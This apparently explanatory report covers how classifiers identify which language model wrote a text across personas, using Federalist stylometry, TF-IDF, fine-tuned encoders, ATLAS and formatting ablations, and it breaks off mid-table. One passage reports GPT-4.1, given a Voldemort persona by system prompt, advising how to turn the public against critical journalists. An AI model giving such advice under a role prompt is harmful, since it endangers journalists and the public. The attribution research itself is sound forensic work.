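# Stylistic fingerprints that identify the source language model across personas

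## What is a stylistic fingerprint, and what would make it a property of the network?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, differ in their habits of word choice, grammar and layout. When those habits are distinctive enough to reveal which model produced a text, they make up the model's stylistic fingerprint. Researchers call the task of identifying the model, or the family of models, behind a text source attribution. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program that picked the right source among five chat models 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The same models will also write as somebody else on request, such as a pirate or a named novelist, and much of the fingerprint survives the change of voice. Everyday talk about "the model" blurs some distinctions that affect what we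 can conclude from this.

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, was used to identify the authors of anonymous or disputed texts long before language models existed. Its best-known case is the Federalist Papers, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to the same twelve essays. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) compared the two men's writing by counting words. Sentence length didn't distinguish them, since they averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words a sentence. Words like "war" didn't help either, because their frequency depends on an essay's subject. Mosteller and Wallace relied instead on function words, common grammatical words such as "by", "to" and "upon", which an author uses at a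 rate "nearly invariant under change of topic". Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in every thousand words, Madison about once in six thousand. By combining many such differences, most of them much smaller, they assigned all twelve papers to Madison. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, where they put the odds at 80 to 1 after marking down their own figures. They also warned that the rates of some function words, particularly pronouns and auxiliary verbs, vary with context.

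The trouble with context is worse with a language model because the model can change its speaker as well as its subject in the same line, while Hamilton remained the same person whatever he wrote about.

### From tokens to characters

A language model works on tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next (its next-token probability). The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A stylistic habit is a skew in these probabilities. For instance, one network may give "However" twice the probability that another does at the start of a sentence.

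Developers train such a network in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well how books, articles, code and forum threads continue. The resulting base model can continue almost any document in a matching style and has no settled voice. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example dialogues and rewards for good replies, until the network reliably answers as a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the first stage as learning to simulate many characters and the second as refining one of them, but they say they are unsure how complete this account is.

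A persona is the character a model is asked to speak as. Operators usually request one through a system prompt, the text they place before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Some writers use the word "persona" more broadly. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), it means whatever persists across one speaker's documents, including traits, values and style, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has only one persona. Under this definition, a request for a new persona is also a request for a new style, and a model whose fingerprint survives the request has not fully adopted the persona.

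### The network, the assistant and the pirate

If a user asks a model why bread rises and gives no further instruction, it answers as the default assistant, the character that post-training made its usual voice. It explains that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. If the system prompt asks for a pirate, the answer might describe the yeast as a greedy crew belching in the hold. If it asks for a Victorian doctor, the answer might dwell on fermentation, digestion and the wickedness of bakers who add alum. The same network, with the same weights, produces all three answers.

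Now suppose each answer ends with an offer to explain sourdough as well, which nobody asked for and which isn't typical of pirates. Two explanations fit the three answers. The offer could be a habit of the network, which would appear in any character the network wrote. It could just as well be a habit of the default assistant, because post-training rewarded helpfulness in that character and the pirate may be a thin layer on top of it.

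Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. When a chatbot miscounts the r's in "strawberry", they attribute the mistake to the author, because the network probably lacks the correct number and so cannot write a character who knows it. They attribute a preference against answering harmful requests to the character. Style is harder to place and could belong to either. A commercial chatbot also combines a network with a system prompt and other software. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that some services pass a single conversation back and forth between a standard model and a reasoning model. What a user takes for one chatbot's style may therefore be a blend of two networks' styles.

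Researchers can measure how far the default assistant is from other characters, at least inside the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles. They asked every role the same 240 questions under five differently worded system prompts, for 1,200 answers per role. They also collected default answers to the same questions, using either instructions such as "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt. They then compared the network's internal activity across roles. The default assistant lay almost at the end of the main dimension along which the roles differed, close to consultants and reviewers and far from bards and ghosts. In one model, Qwen 3 32B, the pirate was among the roles least like the default assistant.

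These measurements cover internal activity and do not show that word frequencies follow the same pattern. Still, a model's default voice looks like a sample from the edge of what the network can produce, so studying its style only in that voice could mislead.

### What would count as a property of the network

The whole arrangement fits into one expression. Write the network as

p(text | context; weights)

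which is the probability it gives to a text, in a given context, with its weights as they stand. The context includes everything that comes before the text: system prompt, question, earlier conversation. To get the probability of a whole text one multiplies the next-token probabilities along the way, each computed with the tokens already written added to the context:

p(y₁ y₂ … yₙ | c; θ) = p(y₁ | c; θ) × p(y₂ | c, y₁; θ) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁; θ)

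Here c is the context, θ is the weights, and the y's are the tokens. Switching from the pirate persona to the doctor persona changes c but not θ.

In one sense every habit is therefore a property of the network, because the weights fix the entire function. But this includes the habit of writing "arr" when asked to play a pirate, so the definition can't distinguish the network from the character. Beckmann and Butlin report a relevant objection by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers was asking what, if anything, in a language model might be a mind, and he ruled out the model itself partly because its behaviour varies so wildly between contexts that no coherent description fits. The objection does not rule out a network-level style, because a word frequency requires far less coherence than a set of beliefs and desires. But it does show that such a style would need some feature of the output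 that stays the same as the context varies.

A network-level property is a property of the network's behaviour that holds over a stated range of contexts. An invented example is "When this model answers factual questions in English, under any of these 275 personas, it uses the word 'but' between 8 and 16 times per thousand words." Without the range, the claim would be false, since any user can type "never write 'but'". Hardly any claim about style holds over all contexts, because these models follow instructions and imitate so readily. The claim must therefore specify which personas, topics and languages it covers, and whether the prompts may include instructions about style. It must also specify whether it holds for each persona or only on average, because an average over hundreds of personas can hide a few in which the habit vanishes. Mosteller and Wallace met a similar requirement by testing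 their word counts on essays from outside the Federalist, on various subjects and spread over a quarter of a century.

Asking a model for a persona does not guarantee getting one, and a stable style is informative about the network only where the model really adopted the persona. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) therefore distinguishes the system prompt from the behaviour it produces. Lu and colleagues had another model judge how far each answer was in character, and discarded those that did not express the role enough. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues scored how deeply models take on a persona, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a system prompt for Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. If Claude's word frequencies hardly changed under that prompt, the most likely reason would be that Claude had largely stayed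 in its assistant persona.

### Constant level and recoverable source

Once the range is settled, "the style stays the same" can still mean two different things.

A fingerprint can be a property of the network in the sense that a feature keeps the same frequency under every persona, which this report calls constant level. A formula in *LLM Persona Unlearning* is easily adapted to measure this. It scores each text for how strongly it expresses a persona and takes the expected score over the texts the network would produce in a given context. Replacing the persona score with a count of some word per thousand words gives the network's rate of use for that word under the persona set by the context. The word is at constant level if this rate is the same, within sampling error, for every persona in the range.

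It can also mean only that someone who has the text can still work out which model wrote it, however much the rates change. Sun and colleagues measure idiosyncrasy in this sense. They reason that if several models' outputs came from the same distribution, no classifier could beat chance at telling them apart, so accuracy above chance measures how much the models differ.

A few invented figures show how the two come apart. They give the number of times two models use "but" per thousand words.

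| Speaking as | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 12 | 3 |
| A pirate | 8 | 1 |
| A Victorian doctor | 16 | 4 |

Each model's rate varies widely with the persona. A's doctor uses the word twice as often as A's pirate, and for B the ratio is four to one. But all of A's rates are 8 or more and all of B's are 4 or less, so a cut-off at 6 separates the models even when the persona is unknown.

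The source model is harder to identify if one figure changes and B's doctor uses "but" ten times per thousand words. A text with a rate of 9 could then come from A's pirate or B's doctor, and no single cut-off separates the two models in every case. Somebody who knows the persona can still tell them apart, because A's rate is higher than B's for both the pirate (8 against 1) and the doctor (16 against 10). Identifying the source without knowing the persona is a harder test, and researchers should state which of the two tests they are reporting.

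Length matters as well, because one short text can easily land on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the word turns up at random at the rates in the original table, a thousand words from B's doctor will contain it four times, give or take two, and a thousand from A's pirate will contain it eight times, give or take three. The remedy is to add up modest evidence from many different words, which worked on the Federalist Papers.

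A feature's level can stay constant across personas without identifying the source model. If both models write "the" sixty times per thousand words under every persona, the word's frequency can't distinguish them.

Real texts behave more like the table than like a flat line. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated a social network whose members ran on five different models. They took the personas from Moltbook, a platform where AI agents post to one another, and rotated the models so that each persona ran on different models in different runs. They could identify the model from the vocabulary of the posts with 92% accuracy and the persona with 33%, which is fourteen times the chance rate. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because there were only five models to choose from but dozens of personas. Together,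 though, they rule out a constant level across the whole vocabulary, because some of the wording must vary with the persona for the persona to be identifiable, and the model can still be identified.

Even when a text's source model can be identified, the fingerprint might belong to the weights, the deployed system, the default assistant persona, or the line of training that the network shares with related models. Any of these could make the source identifiable.

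It also leaves open what the fingerprint shows about dispositions, which are tendencies to act a certain way under certain conditions, such as refusing a dangerous request or deceiving a user. A model whose style persists across personas may not keep the same values across them. Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the Voldemort persona in several ways, and each version introduced itself as Voldemort. They then asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version built from biographical examples in the prompt declined to help, while the version built from a system prompt, running on the same weights, recommended turning the public against the journalists.

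## How does a classifier tell which model wrote a text?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, in this case the name of a model. Sun and colleagues sent the same prompts to every model on their list and trained a classifier to match the answers to the models. Because every model answered the same prompts, the subject of an answer gives no clue to its source. The classifier can only use the wording, the layout and the points each model includes.

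The study used five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The prompts came from UltraChat, a public collection of instructions and dialogues. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the researchers collected 11,000 answers from each model. They trained the classifier on 10,000 of these and kept the other 1,000 for validation, to test it on answers it had not seen in training. All five models date from 2024, and their developers have since released successors, so the accuracies describe an older generation of models.

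Researchers can match a text to the model that wrote it in three main ways. They can count words, train a neural network to summarise each text as a list of numbers, or estimate how probable the text would be if each candidate model had written it.

### Counting words and word pairs

Word counting is the nearest relative of what Mosteller and Wallace did with the Federalist Papers. Sun and colleagues listed the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in each answer and gave every such term a TF-IDF score (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its textbook form the score is

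x = (times the term occurs in the answer) × log(number of answers ÷ number of answers containing the term)

A term's count is multiplied by log 10, about 2.3, if the term appears in one answer out of ten, but by only about 0.1 if it appears in nine out of ten. Each answer becomes a long list of these weighted counts, nearly all of them zero.

Logistic regression turns this list into a verdict. It has a weight for every combination of model and term, and it adds up a total for each model k:

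s_k = b_k + w_k,1 × x₁ + w_k,2 × x₂ + …

Here the x's are the TF-IDF scores, the w's are the weights for model k, and b_k is a constant. The totals become probabilities through

p_k = exp(s_k) ÷ (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₅))

In an invented example, an answer gets a total of 2 for ChatGPT, 1 for Claude and 0 for each of the other three models. The exponentials of these totals are 7.4, 2.7, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 56% for ChatGPT, 21% for Claude and 8% for each of the others. Training shifts the weights in small steps to raise the correct model's probability across the training answers.

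This method reached 85.5% on the five chat models. It is a linear classifier, so each term adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the words around it. Researchers can therefore see which terms count most for each model, but the classifier cannot use word order beyond neighbouring pairs.

Accuracy also depends on which models the classifier has to tell apart. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, collected about three million texts from twelve models and added human essays as a thirteenth class. Their word-count classifier, which used decision trees instead of logistic regression, scored 53.6%. BERT, a neural text encoder from 2018, scored 71.0%. Guessing would score about 8%. Most errors confused similar models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The word-count classifier recognised human writing almost perfectly, but the human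 essays answered only 15 of the 5,015 prompts, so it may have identified them by their subjects.

### Fine-tuning a text-embedding model

A text-embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. For their main result Sun and colleagues used LLM2vec, which converts a language model into a network of this kind. They proceeded in four steps:

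1. They cut each answer to its first 512 tokens and ran it through the network, which produces one vector for each token. The vector depends on the surrounding tokens as well.
2. They averaged the token vectors into a single vector for the answer.
3. They added a final layer that computes a total for each candidate model. The arithmetic is that of logistic regression, with the entries of the vector in place of the TF-IDF scores.
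4. They trained this layer and the network together, going through the training answers three times. They left the network's original weights alone and trained small add-on matrices instead, a cheap technique known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

The gain over word counting comes from the fourth step, fine-tuning, which lets the network develop features that help with this task. In logistic regression, the researcher fixes the features in advance. With fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 97.1%, which cut the errors from about one answer in seven to one in thirty-four. Older encoders such as BERT and GPT-2 got 91% to 92% on the same answers, so accuracy also depends on the quality of the encoder.

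The classifier also works on answers to prompts from outside UltraChat, though less accurately. Sun and colleagues trained one on UltraChat answers from four smaller open models. It scored 96.3% on further UltraChat answers, and 92.4% and 89.9% on answers to two collections of real users' prompts. When Llama 3.1 8B produced answers under different methods of sampling tokens, the classifier could hardly tell the methods apart. Its best result for any pair was 59.6%, where chance is 50%. The classifier therefore depends mainly on the probabilities that each network computes, rather than on how the software draws tokens from them. Much of the signal is in the vocabulary alone, since shuffling the words of each answer lowered accuracy by only a few points.

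Closely related models are much harder to tell apart. The same method was 59.8% accurate at distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights), where chance is 25%. With only the 14 and 32 billion versions, it was 63.1% accurate, where chance is 50%. These models share most of their training, and a text apparently carries more information about the model family than about the specific model. Many attribution studies therefore try to identify only the family.

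Newer models are still easy to tell apart, at least under favourable conditions. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee et al., 2026) retrained this type of classifier on text from five models of different families, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier scored 99.6% on new texts of the same kind.

### Comparing likelihoods

Ko and colleagues propose ATLAS (Authorship Tracing via Likelihood-based Attribution of Sources), which estimates how probable the exact text would be if each candidate model had written it. A word counter or a fine-tuned encoder instead goes directly from the text to a label.

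To do so it needs an imitation of each candidate, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their networks. Ko and colleagues start from an openly available language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and keep its weights W fixed. For each source k they train a short vector that goes in front of the text, and a small matrix B_k that changes the weights to

W_k = W + B_k A

All sources share the matrix A. The trained parts make up 0.33% of the model. Training on text by Claude adjusts Claude's vector, Claude's matrix and A to make that text more probable, without comparing Claude with the other sources. This produces slightly different versions of one language model, each of which predicts one family's writing better than the original did.

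To attribute a new text, ATLAS runs it through every version and records ℓ_k,t, the natural logarithm of the probability that version k gives to the token at position t, given the tokens before it. The unit is the nat. If one version's value for a token is 1 nat higher than another's, it gave that token about 2.7 times as much probability.

The obvious next step would be to average these numbers over the text and pick the source with the highest mean. But a mean is sensitive to extremes, and one token with a very large difference can outweigh many small ones. ATLAS therefore uses a clipped score. For source k and token t it is

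r_k,t(T) = exp(−(1/T) × Σ max(ℓ_j,t − ℓ_k,t, 0))

where the sum runs over all the other sources j. A competitor adds to the sum only if it gave the token more probability than k did. The source with the highest probability for a token thus scores exactly 1, and every other source scores somewhere between 0 and 1. ATLAS averages these scores over all tokens and over four values of T (1, 2, 4 and 8), and the source with the highest average is its answer. Ko and colleagues call T a temperature, but it has nothing to do with the temperature setting that controls how randomly a chatbot draws its words.

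Take an invented case with two sources and five tokens. Source A leads by 1 nat on four of the tokens and trails by 5 on the fifth. Adding up gives 4 − 5 = −1, so the mean favours B by 0.2 nats a token. The clipped scores come out differently:

| T | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.801 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.685 |
| 4 | 0.857 | 0.823 |
| 8 | 0.907 | 0.906 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.727 |

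In the row for T = 1, A scores 1 on each of the four tokens where it leads and exp(−5), or 0.007, on the fifth, for an average of 4.007 ÷ 5 = 0.801. B scores exp(−1), or 0.368, on each of those four tokens and 1 on the fifth, for an average of 0.494. Over all four temperatures, A scores higher, about 0.85 to 0.73.

The table also shows how T affects the score. When T is small, the score is close to a count of the tokens on which each source leads, and A leads on four out of five. As T grows, the size of each lead matters more. A and B almost tie at T = 8, and B would be ahead at T = 16. Averaging over several temperatures is a compromise between counting the leads and weighting them by size.

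Whether clipping helps depends on how accurate the imitations are. The adapted versions only approximate each source's probabilities, and they are probably least accurate on rare tokens such as unfamiliar names, where a large difference may mean very little. If their probabilities were exact, clipping would discard evidence, because B really would be about 148 times as likely to produce a token on which it leads by 5 nats. Consistent with this explanation, Ko and colleagues found that clipping changed accuracy by less than one percentage point when the texts came from the same model versions as the training data, but raised it by 4.55 points on texts from later versions, which the imitations match less well.

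### How small differences add up

No single word identifies a model reliably, but a classifier can add up small differences over many words. Suppose that, on texts model A wrote, A's log-probability for each word is on average 0.02 nats higher than model B's, which makes the word about 2% more probable under A. Over 200 words, these differences add up to 4 nats. Since exp(4) is about 55, the text is about 55 times as probable under A as under B. If both models were equally likely to be the source before the text was examined, the odds are now 55 to 1 for A. With only 20 words, they would be about 1.5 to 1.

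These are the odds for an average text, and individual texts vary. When the differences per word are this small and the words are independent, the variance of the total is roughly twice its mean. For 200 words, the total would average 4 nats with a standard deviation of 2.8, and the classifier would choose the wrong source for about one text in thirteen. It would be wrong for about one in three texts of 20 words and one in 400 texts of 800 words.

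Actual accuracy also rises with length, though less smoothly. Sun and colleagues cut answers off at various lengths and found that accuracy levelled off beyond about 256 tokens. A single token was enough for around 50% accuracy, far more than an advantage of 0.02 nats a word could produce. Chat models have strong habits in how they begin an answer, so the first word provides an unusually large share of the evidence. A sentence from the middle of an answer is therefore less useful to a classifier than the same number of words from the start.

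This arithmetic wrongly assumes that the words are independent. A recipe that uses "whisk" once will probably use it again. An answer that opens with a numbered heading will usually have more of them, and a formal first paragraph makes a formal second one likely. Treating each repetition as new evidence counts the same fact several times. If every four words carried only as much evidence as one independent word, a 200-word text would count as only 50 words, the total would fall from 4 nats to 1, and the odds would drop from 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

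Correlated terms distort the results of some methods more than others. Logistic regression partly corrects for them because training sets all the weights together, so two terms that always occur together share the credit. ATLAS handles them more directly because each of its probabilities takes the preceding tokens into account, so the probabilities can be multiplied along a text without assuming independence. But they must be accurate. If an imitation of Claude is slightly off for legal prose, it will be off in the same direction throughout a legal text, and the errors will accumulate along with the evidence. Very long odds from any of these methods therefore deserve some discounting, as Mosteller and Wallace's did.

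### Changed conditions and mixed authorship

High accuracies usually come from test texts that closely resemble the training texts. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) built *OpenTuringBench* to test classifiers on texts that deliberately differ from the training texts. They took 41,426 HuffPost headlines and had seven open models write an article for each. The models, which include versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, are small, with 3.8 to 10.7 billion weights. A classifier trains on these articles and then has to identify which model wrote each text produced under different conditions.

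Ko and colleagues ran ATLAS and nine other methods on six of the tests, leaving out the human-written articles. Random guessing among seven models would be 14% accurate. The table lists accuracy in per cent for ATLAS, the best of the other nine methods in each test, and the fine-tuned encoder of Sun and colleagues.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best other method | Encoder of Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
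| New articles, nothing changed | 99.8 | 99.9 | 89.9 |
| More random drawing of tokens | 89.7 | 84.4 | 70.2 |
| Larger versions of two of the models | 99.7 | 99.5 | 86.6 |
| Each model rewrites its own articles | 98.8 | 96.0 | 79.5 |
| Models revise or continue human text | 41.9 | 32.4 | 28.6 |
| Essays instead of news | 95.7 | 62.2 | 41.1 |

Ko and colleagues invented ATLAS and ran the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison could show a smaller gap. Still, the results on essays are good evidence for comparing likelihoods. A program trained to assign labels directly from text can pick up any cue that works on news articles, including cues that mean nothing in an essay. ATLAS has to predict every token of the training texts, and Ko and colleagues argue that this makes it less dependent on such shortcuts. When test conditions match training conditions, ATLAS loses its advantage,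 and two of the other methods do slightly better.

ATLAS drops to 41.9% on texts with mixed authorship, where a model revises or continues something a person wrote. Such texts are common, since many people use a chatbot to polish drafts. La Cava and Tagarelli expected revised text to be difficult because it can keep most of its human author's patterns. If the model chose only 50 of the 200 words, then at 0.02 nats a word those 50 supply 1 nat of evidence, instead of the 4 nats that all 200 would supply. The other 150 words add noise, because a person's habits may happen to resemble those of any model on the list. A model that continues a human passage may well take on some of its style, which also makes the model harder to identify. For mixed texts, Ko and colleagues suggest deciding who contributed which part instead of naming one source for the whole.

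### Models that are not on the list

All the accuracies so far assume that the true source is among the candidates. Logistic regression assigns the candidates probabilities that always add up to 100%, so a text from any other model still gets a label, sometimes with a high probability. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this by leaving out one model at a time. When they trained a classifier without Grok and gave it Grok's answers, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

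A longer text makes it easier to compare the candidate models, but it does not make up for a missing candidate. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models write 325 whole books, averaging about 49,000 words each. They trained attribution methods on nine of the models and tested them on books by the tenth. Performance fell by as much as 70% even with plenty of training books, and by up to 90% with only a few.

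The usual remedy is *open-set* attribution, which lets the classifier answer "none of these." *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a collection of machine-written books in several languages, requires every method to reject a text when its confidence in the best candidate is below a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more texts by models that aren't on the classifier's list, but also more texts by models that are.

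Shetty and colleagues designed a method, TRACE, to make it easier to add candidate models. TRACE runs each book through a small language model and records how high each word ranks among that model's predictions. It then tabulates how often a word of one rank follows a word of another. This table is the book's fingerprint, and TRACE attributes a new book to the source with the most similar fingerprint. Adding a candidate requires a few samples of its writing but no further training of the small language model. They report that TRACE performs well on unseen models.

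Thresholds work badly when an unlisted model writes like a listed one. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini only. It rejects a text if none of its imitations of these three models assigns the text a higher probability than the original Qwen model does. It rejected 74.6% of the texts by Granite 3.0 8B, an open model with no reported training on the outputs of those three. It rejected only 0.2% of the texts by Grok 4.7, which was also unlisted, and attributed 92.2% to GPT. Such a resemblance can hint at how a model was trained, but the attribution is wrong. Ko and colleagues name the fixed list of candidates as a limit of their method.

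### Base rates

Tests of these classifiers usually contain equal numbers of texts from each model, but real collections rarely do. A model's share of the texts, called its base rate, can change how likely the classifier is to be right when it attributes a text to that model.

Suppose a classifier for five models correctly labels 97.1% of each model's texts and spreads its errors evenly over the other four. It then labels 10,000 texts, 100 of which were written by one rarely used model. It correctly labels 97 of those 100, but it also gives the rare model's label to 0.725% of the other 9,900, which is about 72 texts. Only 57% of the 169 texts with that label are by the rare model, even though the classifier's accuracy on each model is still 97.1%.

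The same correction applies to likelihoods. One multiplies the odds before looking at the text by the strength of the evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the text under A ÷ probability of the text under B)

If model A wrote one text in a hundred and model B wrote the rest, the odds that A wrote a given text start at 1 to 99. Evidence that favors A by 55 to 1 raises those odds to 55 to 99, which is a probability of about 36%.

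A company that sorts its own logs can count how many texts each model produced and correct for those shares. Someone trying to identify the source of an anonymous internet post has to estimate them, and the estimate may matter more than the choice of classifier. This problem doesn't show up in benchmark scores. MultiGhostBench, for instance, grades methods by macro-F1, which gives each model's results equal weight in the average, however common the model is outside the test.

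## Which words and formatting habits give a model away?

A classifier's accuracy shows that a text contains evidence of its source, but not where in the text that evidence lies. To find it, Sun and colleagues removed or scrambled one aspect of every answer, trained a new classifier on the altered answers, and compared its accuracy with the 97.1% they had reached on complete answers. They retrained each time because a classifier trained only on normal answers might fail on scrambled ones simply for being different from its training data, even if they still contained evidence of their source.

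### Taking the answers apart

The table shows the percentage accuracy for the five chat models of 2024, for four small open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), and for the base versions of those four, before post-training. Random guessing would score 20% on the chat models and 25% on the others.

| What the classifier received | Chat models | Small open models | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
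| Complete answers | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words only, no punctuation or formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| The letters in random order | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |

The text in the second row is only words separated by single spaces, without punctuation, line breaks or markdown (the typed marks, such as asterisks around a phrase, that chat software displays as bold text, headings and lists). Accuracy on the chat models falls by only two points, so a classifier can do without layout. But layout is also informative by itself, since accuracy was still 73.1% when Sun and colleagues kept the markdown and replaced all other text with "xxx". Words and layout carry much of the same evidence, and a classifier that loses one can use the other, so the accuracies don't measure how much of the fingerprint each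 contributes.

Putting the words in random order destroys grammar, phrases and the opening of the answer. Only the frequency of each word remains, and that is enough for 88.9% accuracy. Scrambling the letters destroys the words as well, and accuracy drops to 39.1%. All five chat models use letters at nearly the same rates. The remaining accuracy above chance may come partly from the length of the answers, which scrambling doesn't change.

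Sun and colleagues also changed the prompt instead of the finished text. On the small open models, asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Differences in length and layout therefore explain little of the result. Asking for plain text lowered accuracy slightly more than deleting the formatting afterwards (93.8%), perhaps because the request also changes what the model writes. In one example, ChatGPT suggested five substitutes for Brie in a numbered list with the names in bold, but when asked for plain text, it named two cheeses in two sentences.

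Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a similar series of tests on eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They divided the features into four groups and trained a logistic regression on each group and another on all four together. The table shows accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 12.5%. The removals accumulate over the first four rows, so each version of the text also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

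| Version of the text | Layout, length, punctuation | Grammar and vocabulary statistics | Words and letter sequences | Text embedding | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Beginning and end cut off | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Formatting removed | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Punctuation, capitals and symbols removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
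| Complete, then paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased, then all removals | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

The accuracies are lower than in the older study, but the task was harder, with eight candidates instead of five, only 799 prompts, and no fine-tuned encoder. The pattern is much the same. Words are the best single source of evidence in every row, and removing the visible formatting lowers the accuracy they give far less than it does for layout features.

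### Does style survive translation?

Classifiers can often identify the source model even after another model rewords or translates its answers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase, translate or summarise every answer from the chat models, and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrase, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after a one-paragraph summary. A fingerprint made of English words should not survive translation, and the researchers concluded that much of what distinguishes the models lies in meaning.

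Translation into Chinese removes some evidence, such as how often a model uses "the", a word Chinese doesn't have. But a translator would normally keep other features of an English answer, including its layout. GPT-4o mini was instructed only to translate the text, which doesn't involve removing headings or lists. Stock phrases can survive too, since an opening such as "According to the text" has a ready Chinese equivalent. The translation also keeps the answer's points, their order and the number of examples.

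The last two rows of Modarres and colleagues' results suggest that layout matters. Accuracy with all features was 71.9% after a full paraphrase, and fell to 55.9% when they also cut the beginning and end and removed formatting, punctuation and capitals. So the 91% accuracy that Sun and colleagues found after paraphrase and translation probably depends a good deal on formatting.

The summaries are better evidence about content. A one-paragraph summary by GPT-4o mini keeps little of the original layout or phrasing, but a classifier still identified the source model 58.1% of the time, almost three times as often as chance. As a measure of content, that accuracy could be too low because a summary drops most of the details, or too high if GPT-4o mini copied distinctive words from the original.

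Sun and colleagues showed a language model pairs of answers to the same prompt and asked it how the two sources differed. It described ChatGPT's answers as detailed, with background and explanation, and Claude's as short and limited to the main points. Whether this difference counts as style depends on how style is defined. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) from its prose (the words that express them). Under this distinction, a habit of giving five examples where another model gives two belongs to the ideas. The habit helps identify the source, but it isn't a pattern of word choice, grammar or formatting, so accurate identification after translation isn't necessarily evidence of a stylistic fingerprint.

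Style and meaning are also hard to separate inside a classifier. Text embeddings are often treated as representations of meaning, and they evidently capture some style too. In Modarres and colleagues' tests, an embedding's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 50.9% as they removed surface features that contribute little to meaning. The embedding also contained a lot of information about the topic, which interfered with identification. When they subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to a prompt from the embedding of each answer, accuracy on the complete texts rose to 83.8%. This requires every candidate's answer to the same prompt, which is rarely available for an anonymous text.

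### Small words, openings and favourite phrases

Function words, which settled the Federalist dispute, also differ between language models. In Sun and colleagues' data, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models. Its terse lists may be part of the reason. For the same recipe, ChatGPT listed "packages of orange-flavored Jello", while Claude left out the "of" and listed "boxes orange-flavored Jello". A low rate of function words can therefore be a side effect of formatting, which is one more reason the evidence from words and formatting overlaps.

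Grammatical patterns can also help identify a model. A researcher can replace each word with its part of speech and count the resulting sequences, such as determiner, adjective, noun for "the old house". *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2025) uses these counts together with word sequences. It describes the fingerprints as slight differences in frequency that models in the same family often share. For example, the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA resembled the 65-billion one.

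Phrases are easier for a human reader to notice. In late 2024, the terms that pointed most strongly to ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude. Many of these are openings or transitions that can appear in an answer on almost any subject. Among the small open models, Llama favoured "including" and Gemma "let me" and "know if". These lists are now out of date. "Certainly!", for example, was a habit of GPT-4o and is a poor clue to the source of a text from 2026.

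Desai and colleagues studied newer habits. They collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, then asked five frontier models to name the source of each text without a list of candidates and explain their answer. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The researchers then pooled the explanations into a profile of each developer. In the detailed profiles, they kept a cue only if a judging model cited it for at least a quarter of a developer's texts in one genre, and clearly more often than for any other developer. The table sorts some of the results by type.

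| Models | Wording | Punctuation and layout | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
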